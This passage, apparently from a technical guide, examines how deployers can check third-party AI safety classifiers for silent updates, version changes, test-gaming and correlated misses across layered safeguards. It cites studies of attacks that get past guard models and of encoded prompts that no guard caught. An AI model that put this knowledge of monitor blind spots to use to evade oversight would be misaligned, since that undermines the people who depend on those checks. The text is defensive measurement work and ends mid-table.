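Researchers also choose which categories to count and where to set the threshold. Azure Content Moderator had categories for sexual content, offensive language and profanity, but none for hate speech. Its miss rates were high partly because it was the wrong tool for the test. *Aetheria* (2025) compares moderation systems, including Microsoft's newer service, Azure AI Content Safety. It counts content as harmful from severity level 2 ("low"), a threshold chosen after some experimentation. A deployer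 that kept Azure's default of "medium" would miss more harmful content than the published result suggests, but would have fewer false alarms.

Disputed labels make some classifiers look worse than they are. When Hartmann and colleagues reread samples of the errors, they judged that 10% of OpenAI's false alarms and 13% of Perspective's were hateful after all. They also considered 12% of OpenAI's misses acceptable. They marked another 9% to 18% of each service's errors as "unsure", sometimes because they couldn't tell why the classifier had gone wrong. Agreement among the researchers was substantial but far from perfect.

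An audit also describes a service only at the time of the test. Hartmann and colleagues ran the error-rate and paired-sentence experiments in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July, but OpenAI had a new model by the end of September.

A deployer can repeat parts of these audits on the current product with its own categories and threshold. Running all 3,728 HateCheck cases would take about two and a half minutes at OpenAI's 2024 limit of 25 queries a second. The cases have been public since 2020 and a vendor may have trained on them, so the deployer should also write new cases of each kind and keep them private.

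## Whether the classifier in service is the one that was tested

A test from March supports a decision in June only if the vendor still runs the same model with the same settings. Often the deployer can identify the model only by its name, and a vendor can replace the model without changing the name.

### How a service can change

After an announced update, such as OpenAI's launch of its current moderation model in September 2024, the deployer knows when to test again.

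*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as any change in behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the language model it protects stays the same.

A changed default can alter results without a new model. Until February 2026, Google's Model Armor skipped its check if the language it detected in a message differed from the one the application specified. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, it now uses the specified language. A message that passed unchecked in January could therefore be blocked in March, even with the same filters.

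A vendor can also use different models for different requests, sometimes deliberately, as when it tries a new version on a small share of traffic, and sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to one of its language models and went undetected for weeks. A deployer that tested the service once during that time could easily have reached only the unaffected version.

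### Perspective's scores from 2020 to 2023

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service, shows how much a classifier can change under the same name. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which the dataset's creators had scored with it by September 2020. The prompts are the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from the web, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

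The text was identical, but the number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper's text reports a 49% decrease, but the figures in its table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases involved crude compound words that the earlier version had scored low. The other changes are harder to judge. Prompts that became non-toxic often contained "black", "white" or "sex", which could mean fewer false alarms about harmless mentions or more missed abuse. The study has no human labels to show which.

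The split would probably have been less lopsided on ordinary traffic. A quarter of the dataset's sentences came from the top quarter of Perspective's scale, so sentences that the 2020 version scored too high were more likely to be included. A later version would tend to give those sentences lower scores even if it was no more accurate overall. A deployer that builds a test set from messages its classifier once flagged will have the same problem.

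The update also changed comparisons between AI systems. HELM, a public benchmark, had 37 language models complete the same 1,000 prompts and used Perspective to score the results. It added models over several months and kept the old scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the completions in April 2023, the share of toxic completions changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. HELM was only about six months old, and its ranking had partly reflected when each model was added.

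A deployer makes the same mistake if it compares this quarter's block rate with last quarter's without checking that the classifier is the same. A platform that blocked at a score of 0.5 and counted its blocks might have reported a large drop in abuse that was really due to a change in Perspective. The effect would also have depended on the category, since threat scores shifted by 0.189 on average, about twice as much as toxicity scores.

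Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't notify them of every model update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the sharpest changes. They recommend that people who run benchmarks keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if its scores have changed.

### What vendors let customers keep

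Some vendors now let customers stay on a particular version, at least for a while.

| Service | Version a customer can keep | How the customer learns of a change |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | None described | General notice that updates happen |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | One dated version | A new dated name; published retirement dates |
| Google Model Armor | Numbered versions, until 90 days after Google replaces them | Release notes; the version number in each response |
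| Lakera | Numbered software releases | A changelog without error rates |

AWS updates Guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing. In its description of the service, AWS mentions no way to delay an update or return to an earlier model, so a test shows only how the classifier behaved when it was tested.

OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for its moderation endpoint, lists both omni-moderation-2024-09-26 and omni-moderation-latest. The second name is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI uses the alias in its code examples, so a developer who copies them will also accept future models. The performance figures in OpenAI's information sheet come from tests of the dated version at its release in 2024, so they won't describe any newer model the alias points to.

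Vendors eventually retire dated versions too. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down several image models on 1 December 2026.

Google's versioning system is the most detailed. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes numbered versions and three main aliases: "Latest" for the newest, "Stable" for production use and "Legacy" for the version that Stable has replaced. A customer that doesn't choose gets Stable. In September 2026, Google moved Stable to version 3 in most regions, which changed the classifier for every customer there on the default. Stable stayed on version 1 in Seoul, so a company that tested the default in the United States and used it in both countries would have had a different classifier in Korea.

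Google Cloud also changed the date of the move. It first announced 31 August, then "on or before" 25 September, and switched on 18 September. A deployer that had scheduled its new tests for the 25th would have run an untested filter for a week.

Customers that chose version 1 or 2 by number can keep it until 17 December 2026 in most regions. After that, Google will send their requests to Stable. A customer that chose a numbered version to avoid changes can therefore still receive a new classifier without changing anything. Each response includes the version Google used and a warning if its retirement is approaching, so a deployer that logs this information can notice the change.

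Even a version number may cover more than one model. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a 20 July 2026 upgrade to the hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content filters under version 3, which Google had released in May. Google released version 4 in September and changed its jailbreak detection in November. Google promises "fixed, unchanged behavior" to customers that choose a version number, but the history doesn't specify whether those customers received the changes. Each version was still "Latest" at the time of its change, so perhaps Google stops changing a version only when it becomes Stable. A deployer that tested version 3 in June should test it again.

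Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI systems, records changes by software release. Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) lists a model improved "based on observed misclassifications" in version 2.0.152. In version 2.0.474, Lakera retrained its model for detecting prompt attacks and updated its content-moderation model "to include customer feedback". The entries give no error rates, and an update made in response to complaints about false alarms, for example, could miss more harm. To find out, a customer would need to run the old and new releases side by side. It could do so because the releases are containers, software packages that it can run on its own machines.

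### Two reports from Azure customers

The evidence about Microsoft's filters is mostly anecdotal. In *Updates to content filtering?*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) described a prompt containing an incident report that Azure's self-harm filter blocked about 60% of the time in July 2025. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that the content filter had no public changelog and that Microsoft didn't announce every update. The volunteer doesn't speak for Microsoft, and the reply isn't proof that an update caused the change.

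Given Donoher's 60% figure, a single test can mislead. If the filter still blocked the prompt 60% of the time, it would let the prompt through twice in a row 16% of the time, so two passes would prove little. It would let the prompt through ten times in a row in only about one of every 10,000 runs of ten.

In January 2026, Lee reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) that Azure had stopped blocking two Korean requests, one for the latest technology news and the other for news about Yemen. Azure had previously rated both as high-severity violence but now rated them low, although the customer hadn't changed its settings. Both requests look harmless, so the change may have been an improvement. The accepted answer to Lee's post covered the customer's filter settings but not whether Microsoft had changed the model.

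### Checking a reference set

A deployer can look for changes by sending the classifier the same inputs at regular intervals. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,121 Wikipedia articles in the summer of 2025. They sent the articles every week to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, using the "latest" alias, and every two weeks to several chat models. The endpoint's results stayed constant between public updates, while the chat models' refusal rates shifted.

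This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't quietly changing its classifier that summer, but it isn't conclusive because the endpoint flagged only 2.4% of the articles. Most encyclopedia text is probably far from any threshold, so a change in how the classifier handled coded threats might not have affected any of the articles. The paper also lists 92 articles with inconsistent flags from the endpoint and doesn't explain the inconsistencies. The researchers kept results from an older OpenAI model in the same records, so the inconsistencies may come from comparing the two models.

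A deployer can make a more sensitive test set from its own messages. Suppose it collects 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable messages, labelled under its own policy, and records the classifier's decisions. A month later, the deployer sends the same messages again. The classifier now passes 40 that it had flagged and flags 12 that it had passed.

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of flip. If the classifier is no more or less likely to flag these messages than before, about 26 of the 52 flips should go each way. The test statistic is:

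(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 15.1 or more about once in 10,000 times, so the classifier has almost certainly become less likely to flag messages like those in the set.

The test can miss a change when flips in opposite directions cancel out. With 26 flips each way, the statistic would be zero even though 52 decisions had changed. The deployer should also compare the number of flips with the number between two runs on the same day. If the same-day runs differ on only five decisions, 52 flips after a month point to a real change. Some classifiers always return the same decision for the same input, and for those a single flip is enough to indicate a change.

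The deployer also needs the labels to tell whether the classifier got worse. The table shows two ways the same 40 and 12 flips could arise.

| | New classifier is better | New classifier is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable messages that now pass | 36 | 4 |
| Harmful messages that now pass | 4 | 36 |
| Acceptable messages that it now flags | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful messages that it now flags | 10 | 2 |
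| Change in false-alarm rate | −3.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Change in miss rate | −0.6 points | +3.4 points |

McNemar's statistic is 15.1 in both columns. The deployer can also run the test separately on each class. In the better case, the statistic is 30.4 for acceptable messages but only 2.6 for harmful ones, so the drop in false alarms is real, but the drop in misses may be due to chance.

Changes on the reference set may be much larger than those in ordinary traffic, especially if the deployer chose difficult messages for the set. Even a better classifier can disrupt a deployer that uses the scores, because the deployer may need to recalibrate its thresholds.

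### False alerts and missed changes

A deployer that repeats the check every week will eventually see an alert without a cause. If random variation alone triggers an alert 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The simplest remedy is a stricter cut-off. Dividing the 5% significance level by 52 checks a year gives about 0.1% per check, which raises the required statistic from 3.84 to about 10.9. The result of 15.1 still exceeds that. But if the deployer tests each of OpenAI's 13 categories separately, it makes 676 checks a year and needs a statistic of about 15.7, so 15.1 falls just short.

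A deployer loses less by repeating a test that gave a surprising result than by raising the cut-off. Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse requests to repeat certain articles about abortion, and sent several of them again 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused the second article in the regular runs. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. A single run could have recorded "Anti-abortion movements" as refused or not refused by chance. A deployer should therefore run its reference set several times at the start, or chance results in the first run will distort every later comparison.

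Stricter cut-offs and repeats reduce false alerts, but they don't help detect changes that affect no message in the set. If an update alters one decision in 1,000, a set of 2,000 similar messages has a 14% chance of containing none of the affected messages. A set will always miss a change that affects only a language or kind of harm it omits.

Partial rollouts are even harder to detect. If the vendor sends 5% of requests to the new version that flipped 52 decisions, a run of the reference set would show only two or three flips. Sending one affected message 20 times gives a 64% chance of reaching the new version at least once, and sending it 60 times gives a 95% chance. But if the vendor assigns versions by account or region, repeats from one account will always reach the same version, so the deployer has to test from every region it uses.

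### Methods built for language models

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect changes in language models behind an API, the interface through which customers send requests. Chauvin and colleagues' method uses prompts they call border inputs. At its lowest randomness setting, a language model picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so most prompts always get the same first token. Border inputs are the few prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the first token varies between runs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

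The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears.
3. Later, send each of the five three more times and compare the answers with the record.

One method uses only a model's answers to check whether the model has changed. In tests on nine open models and slightly altered versions of them, it separated changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only answers cost $67 a year and reached an AUC of 0.88. The new method could often detect a single step of extra training, with an AUC of 0.87.

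They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven have no confirmed explanation.

If a safety classifier returns scores with several decimal places, the deployer can check for changes by sending the same few dozen messages at intervals and comparing the scores. A move from 0.9013 to 0.8874 reveals a change even if the decision stays the same. If the classifier returns only a flag, the deployer can reword a message step by step until the flag switches. The versions just before and after the switch are probably close to the threshold, so a small change in the classifier is likely to affect at least one of them.

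Chauvin and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested. None of these services were language models, so the problem isn't specific to chatbots.

These methods don't measure the classifier's quality. They react to any change, including some hardware and software differences that have no practical effect. A deployer could run a few border inputs every hour and use the labelled reference set only when their outputs change.

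### The case for automatic updates

Vendors have good reason to update without waiting for customers, because attackers keep finding new wording that gets past a classifier. AWS gives new attack methods as one reason for its updates. If a deployer stays on an old version, a jailbreak that works against it will keep working, and people can share it. An automatic update protects every customer at once, including those with nobody to run tests. Perspective's changes also removed some absurd false alarms that would have remained in a frozen version.

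This argument justifies fast updates but not secret ones. A vendor can announce a change the same day without telling attackers which wording the classifier now catches. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to a deployed component, including classifiers, within a fixed period. A buyer may also be able to negotiate a contract clause that requires notice of changes.

An overlap period gives the deployer time to test. Google's 90 days are enough for the protocol described earlier, which takes two or three people about a month. But a deployer that stays on the old version for the full 90 days goes without the new protections until then. Google reserves the right to promote a version early when critical threats require it.

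Running both versions in parallel shortens the delay. The deployer sends each message to both, acts on one version's verdict, and records where the two disagree. It can ignore the messages on which they agree, because those don't affect the difference in error rates.

Suppose the deployer with a million messages a day finds that the new version drops 3,000 flags and adds 2,000. Reviewers read 200 messages from each group and find two harmful messages among the dropped flags and six among the added ones. At those rates, the new version misses 30 harmful messages a day that the old one caught, and catches 60 that the old one missed. It also raises about 1,000 fewer false alarms a day.

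The false-alarm result is solid, but the gain in catches is uncertain because two out of 200 is consistent with anything from about 8 to 107 new misses a day. To narrow that range, the deployer would need to label more of the disagreements, but it would find a harmful message in every 33 to 100 labels, compared with one in 9,800 among ordinary unflagged messages.

To compare two versions of a classifier, a deployer has to send every message to both, and the vendor has to keep both available. AWS customers cannot call an older version, so they can only save their past results and compare new ones with them.

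### If the vendor can recognise a test

All these checks depend on the service treating test messages like ordinary ones. A vendor could deliberately send requests from known auditors to a better model. It could also mislead auditors by accident. If the service stored its answers to repeated messages to save computing, it would keep returning the old decisions for a reference set after an update.

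None of the evidence above shows the vendors doing either. A more ordinary risk is that a vendor tunes its classifier to test sets it knows. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers' models might perform well on fixed test prompts while drifting on others, and suggest changing the prompts regularly and keeping some private.

A deployer can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them through its normal account, mixed with customers' messages and spread over the day. It can also replace part of the reference set each month. The new messages have no earlier results to compare with, so the deployer should keep enough old ones to detect a change.

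Deployers can best guard against a vendor handling test messages differently by testing on ordinary traffic. If the deployer draws a random sample from last week's log and labels it afterwards, the classifier made its decisions before anyone had chosen the messages for a test, so the vendor could not have recognised them as test messages. But a random sample contains very few harmful messages. The deployer can plant more, though the vendor can spot planted messages more easily.

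### Proof of which model ran

A deployer with its own copy of a model can compare the copy with the service. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, sends the same prompts to both many times and tests whether the answers come from the same distribution. This suits an open-weight guard model that another company hosts, because the host might have compressed the weights to save money. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of the models it served.

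Buyers of a closed classifier don't have a copy of the model. They can compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which may show that it hasn't changed since they tested it. But they can't show that it is the model in the vendor's published evaluation, and the model name in a response is only the provider's unverified claim. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own language models and found none that gave outsiders a way to check whether the model in service was the one evaluated.

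Replicate, another hosting company, comes closer. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if any part of them does. A customer can record the hash on the day of a test and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust. Some processors run software in a protected area that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The deployer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from its test. The deployer still depends on the manufacturer and on the protection withstanding attack.

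Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. The vendor publishes a commitment, a code that ties the vendor to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the vendor supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from that input. Creating a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so for large models proofs are more practical for occasional checks than for every message in a live chat.

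Either proof covers only the parts that the vendor includes. In March 2026, for example, Google Cloud changed how Model Armor translates non-English requests before checking them. A proof that covered only the filter's weights would have stayed valid even though a Korean message could have received a different result. The proof therefore also has to cover the threshold, any written policy and the steps that prepare the text.

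If a deployer could confirm that the classifier in service was the one it tested in March, it could still rely on the results in June, provided that its users were still sending the same kinds of messages. The check wouldn't show that the classifier worked well, because a poor classifier would pass every day as long as it hadn't changed.

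## Whether a second classifier catches what the first misses

A deployer that knows its classifier misses 10% of harmful messages may add a second one from another vendor and block any message that either flags. This plan relies on the two classifiers' misses being independent, which testing each one's accuracy separately can't establish.

### The joint miss rate

If two classifiers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of harmful messages that both miss is:

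joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses, which is 0 if they miss messages independently. If each classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% if *r* is 0 and 6.4% if *r* is 0.6. The table applies this to the deployer that receives 1,000 harmful messages a day.

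| Correlation of misses | Harmful messages that pass both | Extra catches from the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second classifier still catches 36 of the 100 harmful messages a day that the first one misses. The other 64 get through, but a deployer that assumed independence would expect only 10.

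The second classifier also adds false alarms. If both classifiers have a false-alarm rate of 2% and their false alarms are independent, the deployer will block 19,580 more acceptable messages a day, almost double the number blocked with one classifier. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, the increase is about 7,800. The deployer does worst when the misses overlap but the false alarms don't. The second classifier then adds about 544 false alarms for each of its 36 extra catches. The deployer could also catch more by lowering the threshold on its first classifier, so a second one is worth paying for only if it adds fewer false alarms per extra catch than lowering the threshold would.

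When two classifiers have different miss rates, their misses can overlap completely even if the correlation between them is only moderate. If one classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and the other misses 40%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.41. At that value, the weaker classifier misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

Published results rarely show how many of the same failures two classifiers catch. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 33 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 8. A deployer that used both would have caught between 33 and 41, depending on how many of OpenAI's 8 were among Azure's 33. GPT-4o flagged 61 when the researchers gave it their own list of hazards, so it must have caught at least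 28 of the 35 that Azure missed. However, GPT-4o had an advantage because the researchers had derived that list from the same incidents. More than a third of the incidents also involved false information, which ordinary harm filters don't try to detect.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Security guides often recommend several layers of protection on the assumption that the layers fail on different inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested this assumption with seven safeguards around a language model. They included a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity, two filters for unusual text, and an instruction that encourages the language model to refuse. The researchers ran automated attacks to see which of 100 harmful requests the language model would answer.

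They distinguish three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests can get past each of two safeguards, when the attacker tailors a prompt to each one.
- **Joint failure:** whether two safeguards let the same prompt through. The formula above describes this quantity.
- **Stack failure:** how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards when they run together.

A deployer can't calculate one of these quantities from another. For example, two safeguards may both be vulnerable to the same request but only in different wordings, so each would stop the prompt that defeats the other.

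As a baseline for shared vulnerability, the researchers attacked the model three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The runs had an average correlation of 0.620, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had correlations above this baseline, by at most 0.026. The three baseline estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair clearly exceeded the baseline.

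The experiment doesn't show that the safeguards were independent, since most pairs had correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also can't show that similarities between the safeguards caused those correlations. Among pairs without the guard model, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the correlation.

If some harmful messages are hard for any classifier to catch, two classifiers' misses can be highly correlated even when the classifiers have nothing in common. Suppose 10% of harmful messages use coded language, and each classifier misses 82% of these and 2% of the rest, with misses independent within each group. Each classifier then misses 10% of harmful messages overall, but both miss the same 6.8%, a correlation of 0.64. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces this explanation to research on software reliability. In a well-known experiment in that field, 27 independently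 written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Measures of joint failure can also be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 attack prompts to every safeguard and found a correlation of 1.000 between a text filter and one of the small classifiers, but only because neither had blocked any of the prompts. The researchers recommend also testing with no safeguard, which makes such cases obvious.

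The full stack let through about 2% of the harmful requests, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six components together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. That improvement was smaller than the separate results had suggested, since only 47% of requests had got past all six when the researchers attacked them one at a time. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member.

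The full stack had a high false alarm rate, refusing 83% of harmless requests. The rate predicted from the parts, which counts every request that at least one safeguard refused by itself, was 60%. The stack refused all of those and 23 more out of 100, because two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects what happens next. Two classifiers that only read the same text don't interact in this way. If the deployer blocks whatever either one flags, it can calculate the combined false alarm rate exactly from their separate decisions on the same messages.

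The study's results may not carry over to commercial services. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two open-weight language models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and no commercial API. On the Llama model, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, a range too wide for a useful comparison. Only one of the seven safeguards was a guard model, so none of the pairs resembles two competing moderation services. The results also depended on the attack, as the guard model let through 3% of requests under one automated attack and 19% under another.

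### Why different brands share errors

Two products can contain the same classifier. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, from the internet services company Cloudflare, describes a filter that runs on Meta's Llama Guard 3. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated in August 2026, still lists that model. Cortex Guard, from the data company Snowflake, ran on Llama Guard 2 when it launched in July 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). A deployer that put Cloudflare's filter in front of its own copy of Llama Guard 3 could get almost the same verdict from both.

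Classifiers with different weights may still share a base model, the general language model that developers train further to detect harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the origins of 18 guard models. Eight started from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from Meta's Llama models. Nvidia's NemotronGuard and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 both started from Llama 3.1. Models with different bases can also share training data. Meta and Google both trained guard models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations.

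Two classifiers can also miss the same harms because they follow the same labelling rules. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the company aligned the model to a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Classifiers whose developers follow that list will tend to overlook harms it omits.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found signs that guard models' categories of harm can affect how much they agree more than their base models do. It compared three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from the web, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge, which is based on a Mistral model, and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.340 and 0.301 between Llama Guard 3 and those two. The researchers point to the models' different categories of harm, since Llama Guard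 gives much more weight to privacy and intellectual property. Kappa counts correct decisions as well as errors, so it is only a rough guide to how often two models miss the same harmful content.

Developers may also train their classifiers to correct mistakes made on the same benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes collecting the model's errors, including those on six evaluation benchmarks, removing those caused by wrong labels or policy differences, and writing new training examples to correct the rest. This should improve the classifier, but if competing vendors use the same benchmarks this way, their products will improve on the same kinds of messages and may keep missing whatever the benchmarks leave out.

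The best evidence that models with a common origin share errors comes from general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer may therefore be able to use shared errors to detect a common origin that neither vendor discloses.

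Highly correlated errors between models from different vendors don't always mean that the models have a common origin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But forecasters that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however they were trained.

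Classifiers with different origins can also miss the same prompts. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus come from Meta, the research institute Ai2 and Alibaba respectively, and have different base models and main training datasets. When Wu and colleagues tested them on prompts that encoded harmful requests to hide them, none of the three caught any, so combining them would not have helped.

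Even so, a different model often catches additional errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code and documents. Two reviews by different language models found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that had written the material. However, two reviews by the stronger of the outside models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

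*CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict when a guardrail's decision is wrong. Compared with always trusting the guardrail, these models raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points for the weaker Granite Guardian and by about 14 for a stronger guardrail, since a better first classifier leaves fewer errors for a second one to correct.

### Perspective's circular role

Errors in Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service, can spread to other classifiers and then go undetected. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter language models' training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Other researchers used its scores as labels for training new classifiers.

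Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless posts in a particular dialect, as researchers have found with African-American English. The error can then spread in three steps:

1. A developer removes text that Perspective flags from a language model's training data. The model sees less of the dialect and becomes worse at understanding it.
2. A researcher trains a new classifier on Perspective's labels, and it learns to flag the dialect too.
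3. Another researcher tests both systems against Perspective's scores. The test counts the new classifier's false alarms as correct answers and can't reveal what the language model failed to learn.

On a test that treats Perspective's labels as correct, a classifier that corrected one of Perspective's errors would score lower than one that copied it. A new classifier that reproduced Perspective's labels perfectly would appear to have no errors, but it would miss exactly the abuse that Perspective misses, so the correlation between their misses would be 1. A deployer that used both would see them agree and might take that as confirmation that they were right.

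A replacement can have a milder form of the same problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Google's Jigsaw unit released for three public competitions. Its scores therefore reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, even though its developers are independent of Google.

Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for this loop as qualitative, and nobody has measured how much of the overlap between today's classifiers comes from Perspective. They also note that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about its service, so similar loops around closed competitors would be harder to see. Llama Guard could create such a loop because, according to Cloudflare, MLCommons uses it to evaluate the safety of language models. If a developer adjusted a model until Llama Guard no longer flagged its replies, a Llama Guard filter would also miss any harmful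 replies that remained.

### Measuring the overlap between two services

A deployer doesn't need to know where two classifiers came from to measure their overlap. It can send the same labelled harmful messages to both services, at the thresholds it would use in its product, and count the outcomes. With 1,000 messages and a correlation of 0.6, a typical result would be:

| | Second classifier catches | Second classifier misses | Total |
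|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier catches | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| First classifier misses | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The row of 100 misses matters most because it shows that the second classifier catches 36% of the harmful messages that currently get through. To measure shared failures, the deployer can adapt a ratio that Ghanem proposes. The second classifier misses 64% of the messages that the first one missed and 10% of all harmful messages. Dividing 64% by 10% gives a ratio of 6.4. Independent classifiers would have a ratio of 1.

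The precision of the 36% estimate depends on the number of misses, not on total messages. The table gives Wilson intervals for a first classifier with a 10% miss rate.

| Harmful messages tested | Missed by the first classifier | Of those, caught by the second | 95% interval for the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 9 | 20% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 36 | 27% to 46% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 144 | 31% to 41% |

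If the first classifier missed only 1% of harmful messages, the deployer would need ten times as many harmful messages to get the same precision. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with their guard model, which let through about 1% of the attacks on the Llama model. They compared its failures between repeated runs and found correlations of −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

If the deployer used the second classifier to find the first one's misses, the second will appear to catch all of them. The test messages therefore need to come from a source that uses neither classifier, such as random human review or planted examples. Planting too many coded messages would exaggerate how often both classifiers miss the same message.

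Wrong labels can make independent classifiers look correlated. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages labeled harmful are actually acceptable. Both classifiers will correctly pass about 48 of those 50. The deployer will count these as joint misses, along with about 10 real ones, and will measure a correlation of about 0.3 even though the true correlation is zero. The second review recommended earlier would prevent most of this error, and here it would cover about 144 messages.

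The deployer can measure the extra false alarms with less work by running both classifiers on ordinary traffic and reading a few hundred of the messages that only the second one flags. Neither measurement shows how the pair performs against people who keep rewording a message until it passes. To measure that, the deployer has to let testers try to get past both classifiers running together.

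## What happens when many deployments share one detector

Different companies can share blind spots, just as two classifiers in one product can. If 100 companies rely on the same detector, they share three risks. The detector may miss a kind of harmful message, which then gets through to all of them. It may break down or receive a faulty update, and all of them lose protection on the same day. Or the vendor may withdraw it, and they all have to find a replacement by the same deadline.

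### One new pattern and 100 deployments

Suppose a new harmful pattern, such as an unfamiliar way to disguise a request for malware, has a 5% chance of getting past any one detector. Across 100 deployments, the expected number affected is 5 whether or not they share a detector. But if they share one, the pattern gets past either all 100 or none, whereas if they use separate detectors that fail independently, it usually gets past between 1 and 10.

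| | 100 independent detectors | One shared detector |
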